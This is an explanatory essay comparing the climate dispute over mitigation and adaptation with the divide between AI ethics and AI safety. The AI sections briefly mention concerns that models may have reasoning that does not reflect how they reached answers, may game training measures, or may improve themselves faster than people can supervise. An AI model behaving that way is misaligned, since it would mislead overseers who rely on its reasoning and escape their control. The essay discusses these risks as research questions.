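# The climate dispute over mitigation and adaptation, and what it teaches about the split between AI ethics and AI safety

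## The two disputes in outline

Climate policy has two main branches. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, or removing the gases from the air, to reduce warming. Adaptation means changing how people live, build and farm so that warming does less harm. For about two decades, many climate advocates distrusted adaptation because they thought it would take the pressure off governments to cut emissions. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was a kind of laziness.

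A similar dispute divides people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The AI ethics community studies harm that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions and surveillance. The AI safety community works on controlling increasingly capable systems and preventing catastrophe. Some members of each community think the other draws attention and money to the wrong problem. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems made this disagreement widely known.

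### Mitigation and adaptation

A coastal city can do both kinds of climate work. It can cut emissions by running electric buses and insulating buildings, and it can build a sea wall to keep out the higher water that warming brings.

The official definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews published climate science for governments. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, part of its Sixth Assessment Report, defines mitigation as "a human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases". A sink is anything that takes the gases out of the air, such as a growing forest. Adaptation is adjustment to "actual or expected climate and its effects" to reduce harm or exploit an opportunity. The city is therefore adapting even if it builds its wall before the water rises, and so is a farmer who plants vines where the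 winters used to be too cold.

Mitigation and adaptation benefit different places. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that the city does not emit reduces warming worldwide by a minute amount, and the city itself receives almost none of the benefit. The sea wall protects the people behind it and hardly anyone else. The benefits also arrive at different times. The IPCC (2007) explained in its Fourth Assessment Report that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that the benefits of today's mitigation appear only after several decades, whereas many adaptation measures work at once because they also protect against the storms and droughts of the present climate. In the technical summary of the same volume, the IPCC expected the effects of mitigation to be hardly noticeable until around the middle of this century.

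The contrast has exceptions. Electric buses clean the city's own air within months, and adaptation on farms in one country can change food prices in another. But the general pattern affects who has a reason to act. A sea wall works whatever other cities do, while one city's emissions cuts achieve little unless enough large emitters also cut, since polluting production can otherwise move to places without limits, which economists call leakage. The IPCC observed that, for this reason, the push for mitigation has tended to come from international agreements and national policy, while most adaptation has come from the self-interest of the people and firms at risk.

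Ordinary policy analysis adds to the asymmetry in two ways. First, economists usually count a future benefit for less than a present one, which works against mitigation because its benefits come later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $100 of avoided damage is worth about $31 today if it comes forty years from now, and about $86 if it comes five years from now. Second, mitigation is easier to measure, which works in its favour. Analysts can express any emissions cut in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a common unit for all greenhouse gases, and rank projects by cost per tonne. Adaptation has no such unit, because a sea wall saves houses, a heat-warning system saves lives, and different communities value these things differently.

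Mitigation reduces all the effects of warming, while adaptation reduces only selected ones, and only up to a point. The IPCC distinguishes between soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, measures may exist but are currently out of reach, as when a poor city cannot afford a sea wall. At a hard limit, no adaptation can avert an intolerable risk, as when an island will be under water even with a wall. Climate negotiators use "loss and damage" to mean both the harm that neither mitigation nor adaptation prevents and the claim to help or compensation for it.

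The dispute is partly about fairness. *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation* (Singh and Bose, 2018), a paper for an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls adaptation "a local challenge created by global actions". Many of the places that most need protection contributed little to the warming and lack the money to protect themselves. When their governments ask for adaptation funds, they are partly asking the countries that caused the problem to pay.

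Those requests go mainly through the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty that governments adopted in May 1992 and that took effect in March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. This is a mitigation goal, but the treaty also calls for special efforts to ease the effects of warming. The treaty has 198 parties, 197 states and the European Union, according to the secretariat's overview, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Membership may not stay universal, because the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2026. It was the first country to do so, according to the explainer *What is the UNFCCC*.

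The parties meet every year at the Conference of the Parties (COP) to negotiate emissions, adaptation and money. COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, was the longest so far and ended without an overall pact. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The conference also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation funding.

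### AI ethics and AI safety

Suppose a large employer uses an AI system to screen job applications. A researcher in AI ethics would probably ask whether the system rejects women or disabled people more often than other equally qualified applicants, and whether a rejected applicant can find out why and appeal. A researcher in AI safety would be more likely to ask whether the system has learned to choose good employees or only to score well on the measure its developers used in training. This researcher would also worry about what a far more capable system with the same flaw might do if people gave it control of something more important than recruitment.

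The AI ethics community focuses its research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, including bias, surveillance and labour abuse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They found some concerns almost only in AI ethics, including the lack of recourse against automated decisions and the use of algorithms to manage people at work. Many AI ethics researchers work in universities and in independent bodies such as the AI Now Institute. They publish mainly at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018.

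AI safety, in the same sense, covers research and advocacy centred on control and catastrophe. One typical concern is that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly, perhaps faster than people can supervise them. Another is that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer, which would mislead anyone who relies on that reasoning to check the model. People in the field work in AI companies, independent research organisations and universities. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect part of their sample from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

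Much of AI safety's urgency comes from the idea of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person can work in AI safety without thinking such an outcome likely. The argument for the work requires only that the outcome is possible, that it would be vastly worse than other harms, and that people can do something useful about it beforehand.

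The two communities also explain AI failures differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe AI safety as tracing failures to objectives that developers specified badly, and AI ethics as tracing them to unequal social systems that AI now reproduces on a larger scale. Both communities speak of "alignment", the effort to make AI act according to human values. Safety researchers see it mainly as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice, because somebody has to decide whose values count.

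### Labels that fit badly

The two sets of concerns are usually labelled "near-term" and "long-term". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of near-term concerns and the risks of broadly superhuman AI as an example of long-term ones. They described two "seemingly separate" communities and thought the separation was a mistake, because policies and collaborations that begin with today's systems could affect how later ones turn out.

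Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four things: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are. An issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, a present-day algorithm that denies loans to people in poor districts has a well-understood effect, yet the inequality it deepens could last for generations. AI safety also covers present systems, since researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning in language models already in use. Under one common definition, an issue is long-term if it arises mainly when AI is much more advanced than "today", so issues become near-term as the technology improves.

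"AI safety" also has a wider meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a definition that includes bias, misinformation, privacy and environmental damage, and objects that researchers who equate AI safety with catastrophic risk marginalize these subjects. Under that definition, most of AI ethics is part of AI safety. The names are used for convenience, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) acknowledges of its own usage, and some writers count alignment research as a third camp.

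Many people belong to neither community, or to both. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, most of whom they reached through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which both communities attend. They sorted respondents by type of work instead of asking them to pick a side, so as to include people who fit neither label. They counted 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. About 71 per cent worked in academia. A sample drawn mostly from a conference for both communities will overrepresent people comfortable between them, so these figures do not represent the field as a whole.

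Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the vocabulary of their conference papers. Of the 4,564 who had written at least two papers in the sample, 27 per cent used only terms from safety research, 22 per cent used only terms from ethics research, and 51 per cent used both. A single term from the other field was enough to put an author in the mixed group, so 51 per cent is a high estimate of the share who work seriously on both. When authors with only one paper are included, the mixed share falls to 18 per cent.

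### The distraction claim

A distraction claim holds that working on one danger, or even talking about it, takes attention, money or political will from another. In the climate dispute, the claim was that preparing for warming would weaken the effort to prevent it. In the AI dispute, the best-known version is that concern about future catastrophe takes resources away from people AI is harming now.

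The second version has a moral component. Present harms fall heavily on marginalised groups, and Roytburg and Miller describe the fear that these groups must wait for justice until speculative risks have been dealt with. The charges in the other direction vary more. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, some researchers on the long-term side say that the problems they study are far more important than present ones. This becomes a claim about distraction only if they add that work on present harms uses up resources that would otherwise go to the larger danger. Engineers make a separate complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide the design of a system.

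The claim that one kind of work takes money from the other holds in its simplest form only if both draw on the same pool of funds and the pool doesn't grow when one of them attracts new support. Different volumes of the IPCC's 2007 report lean different ways on whether the pool is shared. The IPCC's *Mitigation and adaptation* says that policy makers often face the two as competing priorities, with interest groups fighting over limited national funds. The volume on impacts says that mitigation spending appears to reduce what is left for adaptation, but that in reality the two involve different actors and budgets, and direct trade-offs are rare. For example, if a transport department pays for electric buses and a harbour authority pays for a sea wall, cancelling the wall doesn't free up money for the buses.

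Apart from questions of money, doing more of one activity can change the value of the other. The IPCC (2007) included a chapter on the relationship between adaptation and mitigation partly because of the question of whether they are substitutes, where doing more of one makes the other less worth doing, or complements, where it makes the other more worth doing. The same question applies to work on AI's present harms and work on its possible catastrophes.

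The charge is aimed at different people in the two disputes. Climate advocates made it against people who were preparing for local and often imminent harm, while in AI the people most concerned with present harm usually make it. It is therefore not obvious which AI community, if either, is in the position that adaptation was in. Climate negotiators eventually gave adaptation equal standing with mitigation, though adaptation did not receive equal funding. Do the two splits work the same way, and would what eased the climate split also ease the one in AI?

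## How climate policy came to put emissions cuts first

Adaptation was once a respectable option. When the philosopher Dale Jamieson began studying climate change in the mid-1980s, people usually named prevention, mitigation and adaptation as the possible responses. They soon stopped naming prevention, as Jamieson (2005) recalls in *Adaptation, Mitigation, and Justice*. In June 1988 the climate modeller James Hansen told a US Senate committee that, with 99 per cent probability, global warming had already begun. A week later a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2005, and in November another in Hamburg called for 30 per cent by 2000. Public debate turned to how much to cut and how fast, and many people who wanted cuts came to see adaptation as a threat to achieving them.

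### Why adaptation became suspect

Part of the objection was moral. Gore's charge of laziness comes from his book *Earth in the Balance* (1992), where he also called trust in adaptation an arrogant faith that people would react in time. He later changed his mind, as the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. noted in the blog post *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. The post quotes an article that says environmentalists used to see adaptation as similar to putting out a fire on the Titanic, which was desirable, but "the main thing was to change course".

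Part of the resistance to adaptation came from the word itself. Horstmann's *Framing adaptation to climate change* (2008) cites the geographer Ian Burton's 1994 observation that "adaptation" suggested passiveness and resignation, whereas "limitation", meaning limits on emissions, suggested action and control. Richard Klein, who worked on adaptation in those years, said in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that people thought it "meant giving up on mitigation efforts", and that talking about it was politically incorrect.

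Another objection was that adaptation let polluters avoid paying for the harm they caused. Jamieson argued that a policy of adaptation alone would replace the "polluter pays" principle with one under which the "polluted pay". Poor countries would bear the cost, and promises of help would do little to change that. His example was Hurricane Mitch, which killed at least 6,500 people in Honduras in 1998 and did damage worth 15 to 30 per cent of the country's yearly output. Donors pledged $72 million for immediate relief through the World Food Program, but less than a third of it had arrived more than a year later.

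Governments of industrialised countries preferred a third argument, that adaptation was premature. According to Horstmann, they pointed out that nobody could reliably predict what warming would do in a particular place, or separate its effects from ordinary bad weather. A country that prepared for the wrong change might leave its people worse off. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for adaptation than for mitigation, because an emissions cut reduces the risk of both drought and flood, while an irrigation canal helps only against drought. But it is a poor reason to delay measures that would pay for themselves in the present climate. As Jamieson notes, natural hazards researchers had been saying for years that many societies were badly prepared even for the storms and droughts they already had.

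Negotiators also had tactical reasons to avoid adaptation. Horstmann reports that delegations risked looking undisciplined about their own emissions if they raised it. Governments that doubted human-caused warming avoided the subject because planning for the effects meant admitting they were real. Some large developing countries seem to have feared that accepting money for adaptation would lead donors to expect emissions commitments later. Oil exporters wanted help "adapting" to the loss of oil sales that emissions cuts would bring. They got this concern into the same article of the convention as the needs of countries facing floods and drought, and afterwards progress for those countries depended on progress for the oil exporters.

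In 1997 the geographer Robert Kates tried to explain why researchers, too, had paid so little attention to adaptation. According to Klein's 2002 summary, Kates described two schools that both chose not to study it. "Preventionists" thought that rising greenhouse gas concentrations could be catastrophic, and feared that more emphasis on adaptation would weaken society's willingness to cut emissions. "Adaptationists", despite their name, saw no need to focus on either adaptation or mitigation, because they trusted nature and society to adjust without special help. Neither school supported planned adaptation alongside emissions cuts.

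### Who wanted adaptation instead

The preventionists had real opponents. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith, 2010) traces the idea that adapting might be easier or cheaper than cutting emissions back at least to 1980, when the economist Thomas Schelling discussed it in a letter to the US National Academy of Sciences. An academy committee led by the physicist William Nierenberg then took it up. In the committee's 1983 report, Schelling argued that warming would mostly rearrange the world's existing climate zones, and that people had long experienced changes as large when they moved from one zone to another.

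The report began with Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who was worried to learn that synthetic fuels, then widely promoted as a substitute for oil, gave off twice as much carbon dioxide for the same usable energy. He called this a "Faustian bargain" and had Congress request the study. Oppenheimer and Petsonk observe in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the convention's objective, that the report discussed many policy options but never mentioned limiting the concentration of carbon dioxide. Still, the committee did not claim to know that adapting would be cheaper. Two of its economists wrote that "we do not now know" whether the side effects of warming would cost more than stringent emissions cuts.

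Other early work treated mitigation and adaptation as complementary. In 1989, Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, published a book called *Greenhouse Warming: Abatement and Adaptation*. *Climate Change Policy Imperatives*, an article in the institute's magazine, *Resources*, cites the book's title as evidence that serious work on climate had never overlooked either approach.

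The blunter statements came later. In 1998, *Kyoto and Beyond*, in Issues in Science and Technology, urged governments to emphasise adaptation and new energy technology after the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, wrote in 2001 that radical cuts in carbon dioxide would cost far more than adapting to higher temperatures. Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister, called adaptation "far and away the most cost effective approach" in 2006. Some of this advocacy rested on doubt about the science. In December 2007, while governments were negotiating in Bali, IEMA's *Adaptation is best option on climate change* called humanity's role in warming "hotly contested" and argued that a new emissions treaty would make it harder for the poor to adapt. Zinn (2007), in *Adapting to Climate Change*,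 quotes a description of such reasoning as a series of fallback positions: warming isn't happening; people aren't causing it; it won't be a big problem; or it will, and nobody can do anything except adapt.

The United States government also shifted toward adaptation after President George W. Bush renounced the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. Jamieson points out that the government's 2003 plan for climate research had a goal on the adaptability of ecosystems and societies but no comparable goal for mitigation. He thought the 2002 Delhi conference, whose declaration dealt almost entirely with adaptation, might come to mark the point when the world gave up on serious emissions cuts.

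The suspicion was a reasonable prediction of how opponents of emissions cuts would use adaptation. But Lomborg, Lawson and the Delhi declaration all came after the main rules were in place, so it is less convincing as a description of the people who were promoting adaptation when governments wrote the convention.

### A treaty about concentrations

Those rules began with the objective in Article 2 of the convention, which is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a safe level. Oppenheimer and Petsonk trace this objective to several sources. In 1987 the US Congress made it national policy first to slow the rise in concentrations and later to stabilise or reduce them. An expert group advising United Nations bodies proposed limiting warming to a tenth of a degree Celsius per decade, because forests and coastlines adjust slowly. Its members later added a limit of one or two degrees in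 total. The Dutch government used the group's work to argue for stabilising concentrations within "tolerable limits", and most negotiators accepted this at a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in 1989. Article 2 repeats much of the Noordwijk declaration nearly word for word.

Diplomats also had a recent success to copy. Governments had agreed to a framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985, and in 1987 to a protocol that cut production of the chemicals destroying it. In 1990 an IPCC working group proposed the same two steps for the climate. The ozone agreements controlled pollutants at their source, and a climate treaty modeled on them would do the same.

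Article 2 mentions adaptation, but only by ecosystems. Governments are to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations soon enough "to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally". Because forests adjust slowly, the requirement is a reason to limit warming quickly. The article sets no goal for how people should protect themselves.

Jamieson thought complaints that adaptation had been neglected went too far. In Article 4 of the convention, the parties promise to carry out national or regional adaptation measures, to cooperate in preparing for the effects of warming, and to take adaptation into account in their other policies. The IPCC published guidelines for assessing vulnerability as early as 1994. Roberts and Huq, in *Coming full circle*, nevertheless describe the convention's early years as a "single-minded focus on mitigation", and the promise on emissions was indeed easier to check than the one on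 adaptation. Industrialised countries voluntarily undertook to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, so by 2001 anyone could check whether a country had done so. The parties also promised "adequate" adaptation measures but never defined the word. Horstmann cites a legal commentary according to which this promise obliges them to set up a process but not to adopt any particular policy.

### A narrow definition of climate change

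Pielke argued in *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005) that adaptation's low rank had a more basic cause, the convention's wrong definition of climate change. The IPCC used the term for any change in climate over time, whether natural or human in origin. In the convention, it covers only change that comes from human alteration of the atmosphere and goes beyond natural variability.

He asked his students to imagine that the climate changes exactly as scientists expect, with the same storms and sea-level rise, but that the cause is a slightly brighter sun. Under the convention's definition, this would not be climate change, yet people on the coast would still want storm-proof houses and insurance. Students tended to recommend adaptation for the bright-sun world and mitigation for the real one. They then struggled to explain why people facing identical floods should prepare for them in only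 one world.

The definition also affects which costs and benefits are counted. A flood barrier protects a town against both ordinary floods and any extra ones that warming brings. If only the extra floods count as climate change, protection against ordinary floods no longer counts as a benefit of climate policy. Pielke argued that under the convention's definition, nobody would need to adapt if emissions had not risen, so adaptation appears purely as a cost of failed mitigation. He found this accounting in a 1996 IPCC report that gave both costs and benefits for mitigation but only costs for adaptation. Even the side benefits of mitigation could be counted in its favor.

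Pielke thought the missing benefits were large. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had estimated that losses from tropical cyclones in 2050 would be 22 to 60 times more sensitive to growth in population and wealth than to changes in the storms. He also quoted Indur Goklany, a US government policy analyst, on malaria. Without any warming, about 8.8 billion people would be at risk of the disease by the 2080s, and warming would add at most 323 million. Halting warming completely would therefore cut the number at risk by at most 3.5 per cent. Bed nets, insecticide and better treatment could halve the million deaths a year for at most $1.25 billion annually.

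These examples favor his argument because malaria and cyclones already do great damage, and the cyclone estimate stops in 2050, about when the effects of mitigation become noticeable. They show that emissions cuts are a slow and expensive way to protect people from hazards they face today, but they don't show what adaptation could do about the larger changes expected later.

Although the narrow definition made adaptation look like a cost, it also helped vulnerable countries argue about who should pay for it, a point missing from Pielke's argument. In Article 4, rich countries promised "new and additional" money, and poor countries could present it as a debt because the convention deals with harm that emissions cause. If climate change meant any bad weather, helping people prepare for it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary development aid, which donors give or withhold as they like.

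### Planning first, and paying for global benefits

The parties took up funding for adaptation at their first yearly conference, in Berlin in 1995. Their decision, 11/CP.1, divided adaptation into three stages. In the first, countries would study the possible effects of climate change, identify the most vulnerable places and work out options. In the second, they would prepare, mainly by training people and building institutions. They would take actual measures, including insurance, only in the third. The conference offered full funding for the first stage and left the other two to the "medium and long term", without setting a date. In 1998 the parties extended funding to the second stage for particularly vulnerable countries.

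Studying a coast before building on it makes sense, but funding studies first also suited governments that considered adaptation premature. A country could get money for a report on flooding while money for a flood barrier had to wait. The *Online Climate Change Consultation*, a statement by the United Nations office for disaster reduction (UNISDR), dates wider acceptance of adaptation as a complement to mitigation only to the Marrakesh conference of 2001.

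The parties channelled the money through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that governments set up in 1991 for environmental problems that cross borders. The GEF paid only the extra cost of obtaining global benefits. This rule works well for mitigation. Suppose a country can build a coal plant for $100 million or a wind farm with the same output for $130 million. The extra $30 million buys lower emissions, which help everyone, so the GEF can pay it.

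Suppose the same country wants a $10 million flood barrier. The barrier protects one town, so it yields hardly any global benefit. Even when the fund accepted such a project, it paid only for the part of the problem that climate change had caused. If engineers could show that warming accounted for a fifth of the expected flood damage, the GEF would contribute $2 million and the country would have to find the other $8 million.

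The fifth was also hard to establish because scientists could say little about particular places. Pielke quotes a report on the 2004 conference from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which covers United Nations negotiations. By then the GEF was running a separate fund for the least developed countries, but calculating the extra costs was so burdensome, and other donors were so hard to find, that the money was "in practice, almost inaccessible". A GEF project director said that projects with several kinds of benefit were harder to approve because each of the fund's departments wanted its own revisions. Pielke compared the situation to a novel by Joseph Heller, who wrote *Catch-22*.

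The rule kept a fund for global problems from becoming a general aid budget. But it also meant that the countries with the strongest claim to help had to prove how much of a flood was man-made before anyone would pay for protection against it.

### "Lifting the taboo on adaptation"

In February 2007 Pielke and three other policy scholars, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz, attacked this arrangement in a *Nature* commentary, *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*. According to a summary from Sarewitz's university, ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they compared the attitude of climate advocates to the religious right's distaste for sex education, because both groups regarded practical protection as an ethical compromise that would only encourage bad behaviour.

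"Lifting the taboo on adaptation", a 2007 commentary in Nature, argued that even successful emissions cuts could not stop all warming, and that people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as the growth of coastal cities. In the Philippines, for example, the government recognised the danger of a rising sea but overlooked how heavy groundwater pumping was making the flooding worse. The commentary said that treating adaptation as "the cost of failed mitigation" exposed millions of poor people to the dangers that climate policy was meant to avoid. It called for institutions and investment for adaptation at least equal to those for mitigation.

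Critics suspected that they wanted more than equality for adaptation. A writer for Grist, an American environmental magazine, thought Pielke believed that money was limited and that adaptation should get more of it and mitigation less. In March 2008 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Pielke's research had led him to believe that adapting to warming was cheaper and more effective than fighting it. Other scientists told the paper that the call to adapt offered "a potentially dangerous excuse to delay". Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, said that nobody could adapt to the Greenland ice sheet melting or to species going extinct.

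Pielke replied in *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008) that this was a straw man, since a person could strongly support both emissions cuts and adaptation. He compared the charge to saying that support for healthy eating and exercise undermines research on heart surgery. A reader answered that he had the comparison backwards, because cutting emissions is like healthy living and adaptation is like surgery. The reader argued that people may well take less care of themselves if they count on the surgeon. Researchers later tested this psychological claim in experiments.

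Pielke's record supports his denial. He had told the US Congress that "mitigation is good policy", and the 2007 commentary called for parity. But the group's language encouraged the other reading. Sarewitz told his university that an "obsession" with human effects on the climate had obscured "the more important problems" of building resilient societies, a claim that goes beyond asking for equal treatment.

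By then, people who agreed on the policy could still distrust each other. In Inkstain's *Adaptation and Mitigation* (November 2007), the journalist John Fleck accused the economist John Quiggin of assuming that anyone who argued for adaptation must oppose emissions cuts. Quiggin answered that he thought adaptation and emissions cuts were equally important and had been objecting to Pielke, whose record he distrusted. Pielke joined in to say he had supported both for years.

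The most careful reply came from Oreskes and her colleagues. They agreed with Pielke that societies should become more resilient and that nobody had to choose between mitigation and adaptation. But they denied that the critics were attacking a straw man. Because attention and resources are limited, they argued, a call to focus more on adaptation "may easily be read" as a call to focus less on mitigation. They also questioned whether adaptation would be cheaper. To estimate its cost, a planner must know what a place will have to adapt to, and climate models could not predict that. Over much of the American Midwest, the 21 models in the IPCC's 2007 report gave conflicting projections of whether summers would become wetter or drier. This uncertainty is a serious problem for Lomborg and Lawson, who claimed to know which policy cost less, but it matters less to Pielke's case for protecting people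 against the floods and storms they already face.

The newspaper had reported Pielke as saying that the world lacked the will for global emissions cuts. Commenting on Pielke's post, Jonathan Gilligan asked why, in that case, anyone should expect the world to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on helping the poorest countries adapt. Pielke answered that slow progress was a reason to design better policies.

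## How adaptation gained its own place in climate policy

In September 2008 *The Economist* reported that environmentalists, including Gore, were coming to accept adaptation. He told the magazine that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke wrote that this was wonderful news but doubted that much money would follow. He predicted that adaptation would remain "a poorly funded niche topic" if governments tied its funding to carbon emissions instead of to development in general.

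Gore's stated reason was that poor countries needed help. He did not say whether he had been wrong about adaptation's effect on emissions cuts, so that factual question stayed open. Negotiators had acted before him, setting up the first adaptation funds seven years earlier.

### From Marrakesh to Cancun

Governments created three funds at their yearly climate conference in Marrakesh in late 2001. The Least Developed Countries Fund helped the poorest countries draw up national adaptation programmes of action, lists of their most urgent adaptation projects. The Special Climate Change Fund was open to developing countries more widely and covered other purposes besides adaptation, such as technology transfer.

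The third, the Adaptation Fund, received a share of the proceeds from a Kyoto Protocol scheme that let industrialised countries earn credits by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. Its income therefore depended on the market for mitigation. The fund took about a decade to start operating, according to *Adaptation and Indigenous peoples in the United Nations Framework Convention* (Ford, Maillet and Pouliot, 2016). Still, governments now had funds that could pay for adaptation measures, which the 1995 plan had left to an unspecified later stage.

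Ford and colleagues coded the convention and the main conference decisions up to 2014 to trace how the official language changed. They found "adaptation" and its variants only six times in the convention. The word became more common after Marrakesh, but negotiators mostly used it to mean a problem that poor countries had and rich countries had promised to help with. Governments called adaptation a "high priority for all countries" in Delhi in 2002 and again in Montreal in 2005, where they also began a five-year work programme on impacts and vulnerability. Roberts and Huq report that some people wanted a separate protocol on adaptation, but governments never negotiated one.

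The next large step was the Bali Action Plan of December 2007, which set the agenda for talks on long-term cooperation. Negotiators gave mitigation and adaptation parallel headings, and Mayer (2018), in *Enhanced Attention on Adaptation*, reads this as putting the two on an equal basis. Some of the equality was a matter of drafting, and Ford and colleagues noticed that negotiators had simply added "mitigation and adaptation" to the end of most paragraphs in one part of the plan. But governments also began to consider what countries would need over decades, beyond the urgent projects on the poorest countries' lists.

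In Cancun in 2010, eighteen years after the convention, governments declared that adaptation "must be addressed with the same priority as mitigation". The same clause called for suitable institutions to improve "adaptation action and support" but named no sum of money. They also set up an Adaptation Committee to advise all countries, and a process for writing national adaptation plans that cover medium- and long-term needs. The agreement's wording is much better evidence of what governments were willing to sign than of what they did. In 2015, Roberts and Huq still considered mitigation the convention's priority.

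### The island states' proposal

The countries most exposed to harm that adaptation cannot prevent had asked for help with that harm before the convention existed. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, proposed an international insurance pool that industrialised countries would have to pay into. It would compensate small islands and low-lying countries for loss and damage from rising seas. The negotiators left the pool out of the convention, and Article 4 mentions insurance only as one of the things governments should consider. At Marrakesh governments promised to take up insurance at their next conference, but they made no decision on it there.

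The phrase "loss and damage" first appeared in a conference decision in Bali, in the passage on adaptation. The following year the island states went further and proposed a combination of insurance against extreme weather, compensation for gradual harm and help with managing risk. Governments agreed in Cancun to study the subject, and in November 2013 they set up the Warsaw International Mechanism for Loss and Damage. The islands had wanted a compensation fund, but the mechanism's role was to improve knowledge, coordinate the organisations involved, and promote action and support, including finance.

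Negotiators in Warsaw argued into the final hours about whether loss and damage was part of adaptation. Rich countries could respond with adaptation aid if it was, but poor countries had grounds for a separate claim if it wasn't. The compromise placed the loss and damage mechanism under the Cancun Adaptation Framework, but acknowledged that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce.

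The 2015 Paris Agreement gave loss and damage its own article. In the accompanying decision, governments ruled out using that article as a basis for liability or compensation. They did not agree to create a fund until 2022, and contributions to it are voluntary. By the Antalya conference in November 2026, 119 developing countries had sent the fund 176 requests totaling about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

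### Why governments changed course

Roberts and Huq attribute the rise of adaptation, and later of loss and damage, mainly to weak emissions cuts and to increasingly severe forecasts from the IPCC. Their history also contains evidence for two other causes, bargaining by developing countries and the growing visibility of climate damage. All four could have contributed, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

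The timing supports the explanation that adaptation gained its place because emissions cuts were weak. Governments created the three funds the same year the United States renounced the Kyoto Protocol. Even with American participation, the protocol would have cut industrialised countries' emissions by only 5.2 per cent from 1990 levels. The climate scientist Jerry Mahlman said it would take thirty Kyotos to deal with global warming. People who had expected mitigation to make adaptation unnecessary now had much less reason to do so. However, the 1997 protocol already contained the rule that gave the Adaptation Fund its income, so negotiators had begun to provide for adaptation before the United States withdrew.

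The IPCC's reports gave governments a related reason, which was that some warming would come whatever they did. The 2007 report also described thresholds beyond which some systems might be unable to adapt without changing radically. Ford and colleagues think the report partly explains the new language in Bali later that year, and Roberts and Huq say it was no coincidence that "loss and damage" entered the text so soon after.

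But the IPCC had already warned in its second report, in the mid-1990s, that temperatures would keep rising after 2100 even if greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised before then. Governments nevertheless spent the following years negotiating a protocol mainly about emissions. Policy may also have influenced the IPCC's reports, as well as the reverse. *Une brève histoire de l'adaptation* (Simonet, 2015), a study of the first five reports, argues that adaptation was prominent in the 2014 report partly because of growing demand for ways to put it into practice.

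Visible damage is the explanation with the least support, at least for the period up to 2010. The best example is Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines just before the Warsaw conference. Yeb Saño, who led the Philippine delegation, made an emotional appeal for action at the opening session. The typhoon may have made it harder for governments to leave without an agreement, but it did not put the subject on the agenda, because they had decided a year earlier in Doha to set up the mechanism in Warsaw. Hurricane Mitch was about as deadly in 1998, and no comparable decision followed.

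Bargaining by developing countries best explains the form the changes took. Roberts and Huq cite earlier research that credits these countries with getting their adaptation needs onto the agenda around the time of Marrakesh. The results resemble what the countries had asked for, with funds reserved for developing countries and special help for the poorest. But bargaining alone can't explain the timing, because the island states had asked for almost the same thing in 1991 and didn't get it.

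The most plausible account combines these causes. Weak emissions cuts and the IPCC's findings made it hard to keep treating adaptation as optional, and developing countries used the opportunity to obtain institutions they had wanted for years. This judgement rests on dates and texts, which cannot show what governments would have done if one of the causes had been absent.

### From a goal to a number

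In Article 7 of the Paris Agreement, governments adopted a global goal on adaptation, which is to improve people's capacity to adapt, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability. They recognised that more mitigation can reduce the need for further adaptation, and in that sense the agreement treats the two as partial substitutes. But they also wrote that the need for adaptation was already significant, and did not conclude that it should wait.

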